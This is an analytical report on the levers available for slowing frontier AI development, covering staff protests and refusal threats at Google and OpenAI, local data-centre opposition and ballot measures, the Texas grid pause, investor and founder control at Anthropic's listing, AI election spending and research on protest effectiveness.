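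### When staff acted together

Google staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. In the spring of 2018 more than 4,000 employees, about one in twenty of the parent company's workforce, signed a letter asking Google to cancel its contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

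The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, which Google's parent company earned in roughly half an hour, although internal emails showed that managers hoped for much more. So giving up the contract cost Google little, and the company wanted to keep its engineers. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the project. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. By then several of its rivals were selling AI to the military, and no comparable staff campaign forced it to restore the promise.

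A larger protest in November 2018 got a faster result. About 20,000 Google employees walked out for part of a day over the company's handling of sexual harassment, and within about a week Google stopped forcing staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration. Again, meeting the demand probably cost the company little.

OpenAI's staff made the most powerful threat on record, in support of their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Within three days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

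OpenAI could not have survived losing nine in ten employees, so D was close to the value of the whole company. The threat was also unusually credible, because Microsoft had publicly offered jobs to all of them. And the staff stood to gain from winning, since a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion was in doubt without Altman. A strike threat aimed at a slowdown would have neither advantage, because the rivals who would hire the strikers are companies they also want to slow, and success might lower the value of the strikers' own shares.

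Staff at competing companies have started to act together. Early in 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing AI developers to drop their limits on military use, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging such limits, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signatories wrote that the government's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand". OpenAI took a Pentagon contract anyway and reworded it within days. The staff letter was only one of several pressures on the company at the time.

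Unions are weak at the frontier developers. According to press reports in 2025, about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London wanted to join a union, partly in protest at military contracts. No group of employees at a frontier developer is known to have gone on strike for a slowdown in AI development.

### Why a few hundred people could delay a model

OpenAI named only about 280 contributors in its technical report on GPT-4. Companies have grown since, but the group that knows how to train a frontier model is still a small part of the staff. Before a large training run, researchers do many small experiments to choose data, a model design and settings that will still work at a much larger scale. During the run, chips fail and the model's error rate sometimes jumps, and somebody has to decide whether to continue, restart from an earlier copy of the model or change the settings. A developer can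 hire capable replacements, but much of this knowledge is not written down, and they would need months to learn which shortcuts had already failed.

Suppose 300 of these researchers refuse to work on the next model, delaying it for as long as they refuse. By the earlier estimate, each month of delay costs a company about Anthropic's size roughly $11 billion, or about $37 million per refuser. In 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, so companies do offer sums of this size to a few individuals.

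A conditional pause pledge has an expected cost of about $400 million. A 4% chance of a one-month refusal has an expected cost of $440 million, so a developer that saw even that much risk would do better to sign. A one-month halt is harder to win, because it would cost the company about as much as waiting out a one-month refusal. The company would agree only if it expected the refusal to last longer than a month.

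Staff are also in a stronger position than striking miners because many have already earned a great deal, so their employer has less reason to doubt that they could go without pay for years. If researchers at several developers refused at the same time, they would bring about a coordinated slowdown without any agreement between the companies. Competition law is generally more lenient towards workers who act together than towards firms that do, though workers' legal protection is most secure in disputes about pay and conditions.

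### What weakens the threat

The first obstacle is pay, because developers give much of it in shares that employees receive in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves or is dismissed loses the rest. At OpenAI's reported average share grant of $1.5 million a year, a researcher with two years of instalments left would give up $3 million. Doubling the grants of 300 people for a year would cost the company $450 million. That is about the expected cost of the pledge, so for a company facing a united refusal, signing might cost no more than paying staff to drop their refusal.

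While a company is private, its staff can sell shares only when it arranges a sale. Once Anthropic's listing allows its staff to sell on the open market, those who joined early will have enough money to leave whenever they like. The listing will also make some of them more sensitive to a fall in the share price, at least until they have sold.

Foreign staff risk more by refusing work, because an engineer on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, usually has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. American labour law protects a strike over wages better than one over what the company makes, so a developer might be free to dismiss people who refused to train a model.

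A larger problem is that staff who resign can join rival developers. If 50 researchers leave OpenAI and 40 of them join Anthropic or Meta, OpenAI loses 50 people but the industry loses only ten. The same kind of substitution limited the ChatGPT boycott. Resignations can therefore punish one company for a broken promise, but they do little to slow the whole industry. Refusal inside several companies at once would avoid this problem, and the range of companies represented among the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that it is at least imaginable. About three quarters of the first day's signatories came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

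The staff's leverage may also be shrinking, because AI does more of the research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, so those two figures deserve some doubt. Also in September, OpenAI claimed to have an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people still set its priorities.

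For now, these AI tools may make the remaining staff more important. If one researcher directs work that used to need five, that researcher's refusal stops five times as much work. Staff lose this leverage once the AI can also choose the experiments and judge the results. Those who would consider refusing therefore have a reason to do so before their employers can manage without them. The *Pacing the Frontier* signatories, however, asked only for tools that may take years to build.

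### Who counts the blocked data centres

Opposition to data centres has progressed much further than any movement among staff. Three organisations have published totals for American projects that local resistance has stopped or delayed, and the totals differ widely.

| Counted by | Period | Projects | Value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Not given | $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
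| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Heatmap | January to September 2026 | Not given | $260 billion | Cancelled |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | Not given | $130 billion | Cancelled |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Stopped |

The figure for 2025 comes from PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*. The two quarterly figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026).

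Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, relies on public documents such as news reports, legal filings and social media, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). The report's author, Miquel Vila, admits that this method has some weaknesses, since companies are proposing more data centres, which gives more towns one to object to, and growing press interest makes objections easier to find.

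The energy news site Heatmap used public records and financial information for its *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that Heatmap thinks its total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. It also reports that about half of the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, and that opposition now threatens about $1 trillion of investment.

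Relae counted 16 cancelled projects in the third quarter, half of Heatmap's total. Local governments formally rejected seven of them and stopped four with zoning bans, and companies withdrew the other five, according to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026). The difference is so large that all the totals should count as rough estimates at best.

None of the three published the projects' electrical capacity. Nvidia's chief executive has put the price of a gigawatt of AI data centre at $50 billion or more, with chips the largest part. At that price, $260 billion would buy roughly five gigawatts. If the companies' announced figures covered only land, buildings and power, which cost about $15 billion a gigawatt, the total would be about 17 gigawatts.

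### Moratoria and ballots

Towns and counties have begun to restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists several cases. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned new projects until 2031 to protect its water supply. Legislators in 14 states introduced bills for statewide moratoria early in 2026, and Maine's came within one vote of passing the House. New York has since imposed a statewide moratorium.

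On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many of the measures are narrow. Some apply only to sites that use more than 25 megawatts, and others last only 180 days.

The vote is the best example so far of opponents with little money beating the technology industry. Companies and their allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to a campaign group cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues for an advocacy outlet, reports that about 266,000 people voted and 77% of them chose restrictions. Those roughly 205,000 people are some 500 times the highest count for an AI safety march in San Francisco. They did not have to pressure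 a company into giving way, because a local government can refuse permission.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid, and no more could go forward until the audit was complete. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres, while the state's record peak demand was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres too.

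The order may not have covered sites in about 50 counties outside the main grid, or sites that generate all their own power, according to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Campaigners found that the environmental agency was still clearing some construction permits in October. The agency then suspended those permits and made applicants file on paper.

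The freeze on environmental permits lasted less than two months. Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the agency resumed normal reviews in the middle of the month, before the grid operator had published its findings (HPPR, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). The grid operator planned to present its audit on 10 December. The first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, for a $24 billion project (Kern, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, 2026). Gina Hinojosa, who succeeds Abbott in January, has promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passes new laws.

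Construction already under way continued. By September, builders had delivered six of the eight buildings at a large campus in Abilene, part of OpenAI's Stargate project. A moratorium on approvals mostly affects data centres due to open in 2028 or later, so even a strict one would take a couple of years to limit anyone's computing capacity.

### Cancelled, moved or never real

The biggest technology companies expect to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. The $260 billion in cancelled projects that Heatmap counted is about a third of that, but the two sums are not directly comparable. A project's announced value covers several years of spending, and some of the cancelled projects belonged to developers with no connection to those companies. The $800 billion is also worldwide, and includes chips that a company can install elsewhere if one town rejects its data centre.

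Some of the cancelled projects would never have been built anyway, because companies often apply for power in several places for a single data centre. Texas now requires them to disclose duplicate requests for this reason. Thomas Gleeson, the state's chief utility regulator, said of the Texas queue that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A town that rejects one of several applications for the same data centre delays it very little.

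By March 2025, opponents had blocked data centre projects worth $18 billion and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch's first count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Some of the delayed projects would have been late anyway. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) notes that perhaps half the American projects due to open in 2026 will miss their dates, and that trouble getting electricity is a big reason.

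Companies that move a project to another state can find land and a friendly council there and still wait years for a power supply, Neil Osnato, who runs an analytics firm, told the Russian outlet The Insider. He added that nobody had yet shown that local resistance was slowing the overall expansion. The article, *В 10 штатах США на промежуточных выборах будут решать* (2026), reports that the capacity of American data centres under construction grew by 48% between December 2025 and June 2026. In those six months Data Center Watch counted $198 billion of blocked or delayed projects. Growth might have been faster without the opposition, and construction figures would not yet reflect projects abandoned during planning.

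If capacity keeps growing at that pace, a lost share x of it delays the industry by

delay = ln(1 / (1 − x)) / g,

where g is the growth rate. Growth of 48% in six months makes g about 0.78 a year. Opponents who permanently removed 10% of new capacity would set the industry back by about seven weeks, and those who removed a third would set it back by about six months. To match a one-month halt they would have to remove about 6%. A developer could also protect its training runs by giving customers less computing, so its models might slip by less than its buildings.

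### Whose movement is it?

Most of the residents do not share PauseAI's aims. According to Data Center Watch, they are mainly concerned about higher electricity bills, water use, noise, property values and lost green space. A March Gallup poll that Slade and colleagues cite found that 70% of Americans disapproved of data centres and that 72% of respondents named environmental or quality-of-life concerns. Denning also lists the threat to jobs as a reason for opposition, but none of the ballot measures limited what a company could do with the computers inside a data centre.

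The clearest evidence that local opposition to data centres differs from AI safety protest is that companies can settle with residents. In October Amazon dropped a plan for four data centre buildings on a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia. It will turn most of the land over to housing and other uses, and give the county 25 acres and $5 million, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026). In Pennsylvania a developer offered households $10,000 each to support a project, according to UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed*. A resident who fears a higher electricity bill might reasonably accept such an offer, but someone who fears human extinction has no reason to, and would be no safer if Amazon built the same data centre in another state.

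The residents' campaigns are not AI safety mobilization, so their 205,000 votes should not be added to the count of marchers. But a local ban affects a developer the same way whatever the voters' motives. AI safety groups could help with petitions and hearings where the vote is close, as the partners in the Freeze AI walkout have begun to do with their signs about water. They would have to be honest with their allies, who may lose interest once a company pays for its own power plant.

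### Which comes nearer to the cost of slowing

The Loudoun campaign shows that a company may lose only a small part of a project's headline value. Amazon paid $427 million for 122 acres. The 25 acres it is giving away have a stated value of $65 million. At the same value per acre, the 97 it keeps would be worth about $250 million, and its loss, including the $5 million, would be about $180 million. That is a large loss for one county's residents to cause, nearly half the expected cost of a conditional pause pledge. But Amazon is an AI developer's landlord and supplier, not a leading model developer itself, and the residents were not asking for a pledge.

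Data-centre resistance adds so little to D mainly because a developer that signed a pledge would face the same hearings and ballot measures the next day. Resistance can still slow AI without anyone conceding anything. If it held back the whole American industry by a month, a company about Anthropic's size would lose roughly $5.6 billion, the earlier estimate for a halt that its rivals shared. Owners of finished data centres would recover some of their losses by charging higher rents, while developers that rent their computing would pay more.

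Refusal by staff comes closer to matching what a slowdown would cost the company, because staff could demand a slowdown and return to work when they got it. It would take about 300 key staff at one company. Comparable groups have been larger than that, with more than 4,000 signatures gathered by Google's staff in 2018 and more than 700 by OpenAI's in 2023. But nobody has yet persuaded that many highly paid researchers to risk their jobs for a demand that might lower the value of their own shares.

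Researchers could reduce the risk of refusing by making a conditional promise like the one Stop the AI Race demands of their bosses. Each could promise privately, through a trusted third party, to refuse work on the next model if 300 colleagues promised the same. Nobody would be exposed until the total was reached, and a company that learned of the list would not know how close it was to that total.

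## Pressure through investors and governments

Much of what the 1960 sit-ins cost Southern stores came from white shoppers staying away rather than from the students themselves. AI safety protesters may likewise do little damage directly but influence investors and governments, who can do far more. Investors can cut a developer's value by billions of dollars in an afternoon, and a government can order it to stop training. An estimate of D that counts only blocked doors and cancelled subscriptions leaves out these effects.

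### What half a percent is worth

King and Soule found that share prices fell by 0.4 to 1.0 percent around a reported protest. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing price, counting shares it may still have to issue, so a fall of 0.5 percent would reduce its value by $7.5 billion. That loss isn't directly comparable to the $11 billion in revenue that a month's halt would cost, because a valuation is today's price for all of a company's future profits. A halt would also lower the valuation.

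How far the valuation would fall depends on whether the company catches up. If a month's halt only delayed every future profit by a month, investors who want a return of 10% a year would pay about 0.8% less for the company, a loss of $12 billion. If instead revenue were tripling every year and never made up the lost month, it would be almost 9% lower in every later year, and a proportional fall in the valuation would be about $130 billion. A $7.5 billion fall is about three-fifths of the first figure and a seventeenth of the second.

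Investors, however, may consider short delays harmless or even prudent. If Anthropic's shares rose for that reason on the day of Amodei's six-week delay, C measured in share value could be close to zero.

A lower share price takes cash from a company only when it is selling shares. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 each, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so a price 0.5% lower would have cost it about $400 million. That is also the estimated cost of signing a conditional pause pledge. A developer is therefore most exposed to bad publicity in the weeks before it fixes its share price. Anthropic fixed its price on Wednesday 18 November, and protesters blocked doors in San Francisco and New York the next day, too late to affect it.

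OpenAI expects to list in 2027, which will give activists another chance to influence investors. They would need long newspaper stories more than large crowds. A boycott would probably not help, since BYU News reports that boycotts made no difference to share prices in King and Soule's study. Anthropic's listing is still a discouraging precedent, because buyers paid more than the price range it first proposed despite a year of hunger strikes, marches and sit-ins.

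### Swings that would hide a protest

King and Soule followed prices for only five trading days after each protest, so they could not say whether the falls lasted. Such a fall would be hard to detect at Anthropic. In late October, some investors cut their estimate of its value from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, according to a Reuters report in the Arizona Daily Star. That drop of roughly $500 billion is about 67 times the $7.5 billion.

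The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $97.17. The fall reduced the company's market value by about $190 billion. More such swings are likely. The bank Truist studied 32 of the biggest listings ever and found that more than half fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026).

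If the shares typically move by 4% in a day for other reasons, an average fall of 0.5% would stand out clearly only after about 250 well-reported protests. Managers might still react to the headlines, but they could not tell how much a particular protest had cost the shareholders.

Shareholders may also want the opposite of what the protesters want. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts could decide that Anthropic is slow and too safe. In that case, going public would have made it harder for Anthropic to slow down.

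### Investors who cannot outvote the founders

Shareholders who agreed with the protesters could not force Anthropic to act on their demands. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that any four of them can decide how to cast it. The prospectus states that buyers of ordinary shares cannot swing a vote "regardless of how they vote". A separate trust elects most of the board.

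Anthropic's founders are so wealthy that investors have little influence over them. Their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion at the listing price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Half a percent of that is about $107 million per founder. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so each would personally bear closer to $21 million.

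The arrangement would also protect a founder who wanted to stop. Anthropic warns in its filing that its leaders may make decisions that conflict with its financial interests, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* in The Straits Times. Four worried founders could agree to a costly slowdown that a company run by investors might have to refuse.

Meta's experience suggests that founder control has limits. For years the company pushed back against shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and Mark Zuckerberg had the votes to ignore them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue, which no shareholder vote could have forced it to do. That amount is more than the estimated cost of a month's halt.

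### What Anthropic told investors to fear

More than 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus describe risks, and public hostility comes up repeatedly, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company wrote that opponents of data centres had become better organised across jurisdictions and that its prominence could draw them to projects linked with it. It is expanding its data centres abroad partly for this reason, according to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*. Raimonde's *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* quotes a warning that the brand faces "heightened scrutiny" over its effects on society, the environment, labour, health and safety. The company also wrote that some investors may decide not to buy the shares.

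Some of this pressure already costs money. Anthropic has promised to pay for grid upgrades and new power generation, and has warned that this could raise its operating costs, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In September, Oracle, which was planning a New Mexico campus to supply OpenAI, invoked force majeure, a contract clause that excuses delays outside a company's control. Opposition from environmental groups and regulatory setbacks had complicated its plans for power.

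These warnings are not standard text, though a mention in a prospectus proves little by itself. SpaceX's prospectus, filed earlier in the year, did not focus on public sentiment, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic seems to think the backlash could hurt it, but it describes the backlash over electricity, water and land in the most detail.

Investors showed the same priorities on 5 November, two days after the midterm elections. Democrats had flipped seven Senate seats, at least 39 House seats and five governorships, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, fell 5.56%, its worst day in 19 months. Reuters attributed the fall to fear that Democrats would slow the building of AI infrastructure (*Democrats' election win spooks AI investors, hammering stocks*). The Paypers reports that the valuation under discussion for Anthropic fell from $1.4–1.5 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion.

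The prospect of new laws cut Anthropic's value by about $200 billion, about 27 times the loss that the share-price studies would predict from a protest. The loss was temporary, as Anthropic sold shares two weeks later at a price that implied a value of $1.5 trillion. Anthropic could not have avoided the loss by making concessions, because a developer that signed a pledge would still have faced the new Congress.

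### From a march to a law

AI safety protesters have had little visible part in this. StopAI has turned its attention to San Francisco's City Hall, but so far it has only a plan to talk to the supervisors. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she was "especially hoping" for Rafael Mandelman, the board's president, whom she knew when she was a professor and labour organiser at City College.

The November rallies had a more developed proposal behind them. In May the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The institute's president, Nate Soares, joined the rally in Washington, according to La Nación. But the rallies took place only five days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, and officials usually settle a summit's agenda much earlier. It would therefore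 be hard to attribute any agreement between the two leaders to a few hundred protesters.

In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centres, which would slow AI indirectly. A few months earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed that developers submit their most advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. Since the midterms, Democrats' calls for independent testing have had more influence. Mandatory testing could delay a model, but it is a much weaker measure than the treaty PauseAI proposes.

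State law has moved further. In September 2025 California required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Both laws came before the first Stop the AI Race march, which took place three months after New York's was signed. Earlier protests by PauseAI and StopAI were small, and there is better evidence for another origin of California's law. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill and appointed a group of experts, whose report the new bill drew on. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Neither law includes the pause in training that the protesters were asking for.

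Events other than the marches can explain most of the politics of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in, the employees' letter on pacing and Amodei's call for a slowdown each reached politicians directly. Polls in 2023 had also found the public wary of AI, long before there were any large marches. In April 2026 a Politico poll found that two-thirds of Americans backed lawmakers who favoured strict regulation or broad oversight principles, according to Newsmax's *Poll* (2026).

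Governments can also put pressure on a developer without passing a law. During Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration in June, the analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected intervention and that such reactive regulation had a "chilling effect" on research. He did not attribute any of this to protesters.

Showing that protest moved policy requires a case where the policy followed the protest and resembled its demand, and AI safety groups do not yet have a clear one. The marches may still have had an effect. Employees may find it easier to sign a letter when people outside their company are saying the same thing, and legislators rarely say that a demonstration changed their minds.

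### Money in the midterms

The developers and their investors also spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The two largest AI networks disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include Greg Brockman and the founders of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants a single federal framework instead of separate state laws. Public First Action wants more oversight and got half of its money from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

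| Spender | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised | One federal framework for AI |
| Public First Action | $80 million raised | More government oversight |
| Guardrails Alliance | At least $1.3 million spent on campaigns | Defeating candidates the AI industry backs |
| Anthropic's lobbying, first quarter of 2026 | $1.6 million | Its own interests in Washington |
| OpenAI's lobbying, first quarter of 2026 | $1 million | Its own interests in Washington |
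| PauseAI's British branch, one year | About $130,000 | A global pause |

Leading the Future has enough money to run PauseAI's British branch for more than 900 years. The gap between the industry and everyone who wants limits is much smaller, because Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, funds candidates who want oversight of the whole industry, though not a halt. Members of Stop the AI Race also march to Anthropic's offices.

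The money worked best in primaries, where few people vote and many candidates are unknown. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's AI law, and he lost his race for Congress in June. Al Olszewski, a Republican in Montana, told the Los Angeles Times that he "got crushed" (*'I got crushed'*, 2026) when he lost his primary by 30 points. A group backed by Brockman had spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

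The networks then pulled back. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the networks put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept's reporter thinks they pulled back because they had seen how the public felt about data centres and AI. Two AI-linked committees together spent $4.8 million backing the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

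In September Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. QuitGPT had demanded that OpenAI's executives stop funding the industry's political committees, so his withdrawal met at least part of that demand. But the industry's general retreat would explain the timing just as well, and no report gives the boycott as his reason.

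Candidates of both parties also helped the opponents, spending more than $35 million on advertisements against data centres by August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*. The two AI networks had together spent about $37 million on congressional races by June. In exit polls, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor, though the question combined the two, and Reuters attributed the Democrats' victory mainly to dissatisfaction with Trump and the war in Iran. Heavy spending can end one legislator's career, which may be enough to make others cautious, but it did not protect the industry from an unpopular issue.

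### Whether protest changes minds

Protests by other movements appear to have had some influence on governments. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues, 2013) compares places where it rained during the conservative Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009 with places where it stayed dry. Rain reduced attendance for reasons unrelated to local politics, so the comparison comes close to an experiment. Where it stayed dry, the movement grew stronger, Republicans won more votes in 2010, and members of Congress voted more conservatively. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote.

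That result came from rallies held on one day in hundreds of places, with a sympathetic party ready to build on them. Stop the AI Race had protests in about 20 cities in November and no such party. The Tea Party study supports spreading protesters out, since 50 people in each of 20 congressional districts may matter more than 1,000 in San Francisco.

Tactics also affect opinion. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, showed people descriptions of more and less extreme protests. Actions such as blocking a highway or damaging property lowered support for the movement, even among people who already leaned towards its cause, because participants identified less with the protesters. Chaining a door would probably lower support for StopAI too, at least among undecided people.

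A radical group may still help a moderate one. Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) found that people who became more aware of the group after the protest also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity. PauseAI could benefit from StopAI in this way, provided the public can tell them apart.

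### What a politician can learn from a crowd

Because marching takes far more effort than answering a poll, turnout can show politicians how much people care. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann modelled protest this way in the 1990s. In her account, leaders discount committed activists, who would turn up anyway, and pay attention when people with moderate views join them. By that reasoning, they would give weight to marchers like Robin Sloan, who joined in July because the demand was narrow.

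The same reasoning can work against a small movement. Suppose a legislator knows that half her constituents favour slower AI but not whether they would change their vote over it. She might expect 2,000 people at a well-advertised march if many would, and 200 if hardly any would. When 150 people turn up, she has reason to think that the support is shallow. She would have been less sure of that if there had been no march. San Francisco's flat turnout between March and November may have suggested that support there was shallow, and the data-centre votes were much stronger evidence that voters care about electricity bills.

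However, a law would cost developers so much that even a slight change in its likelihood matters. If a law imposing a shared six-month halt would cost each developer $25 billion, protests that raised its likelihood by two percentage points would add $500 million to each developer's expected costs, more than the cost of the pledge. The industry could reduce that risk by agreeing to milder limits early, but a concession by one developer alone would not reduce it.

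The best precedent for protest that puts pressure on a company through government is probably the campaign against the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. In June 1979, about two months after the accident at Three Mile Island, some 15,000 people demonstrated at the site. The accident had killed nobody, but it shifted the argument from the cost of electricity to safety. In 1983 the county said that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part in emergency planning, and the state supported it. The company finished the plant for around $6 billion but agreed in 1989 to close it, before it had sold any power commercially.

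The marchers could not have imposed a $6 billion loss without an accident that made people listen and a county whose cooperation the plant needed. AI has now had accidents, though none has frightened the public as much as Three Mile Island did. But no American authority has to approve a training run, so after the Hugging Face break-in protesters had no official they could press to refuse one. They will have such an official if Congress makes independent testing compulsory.
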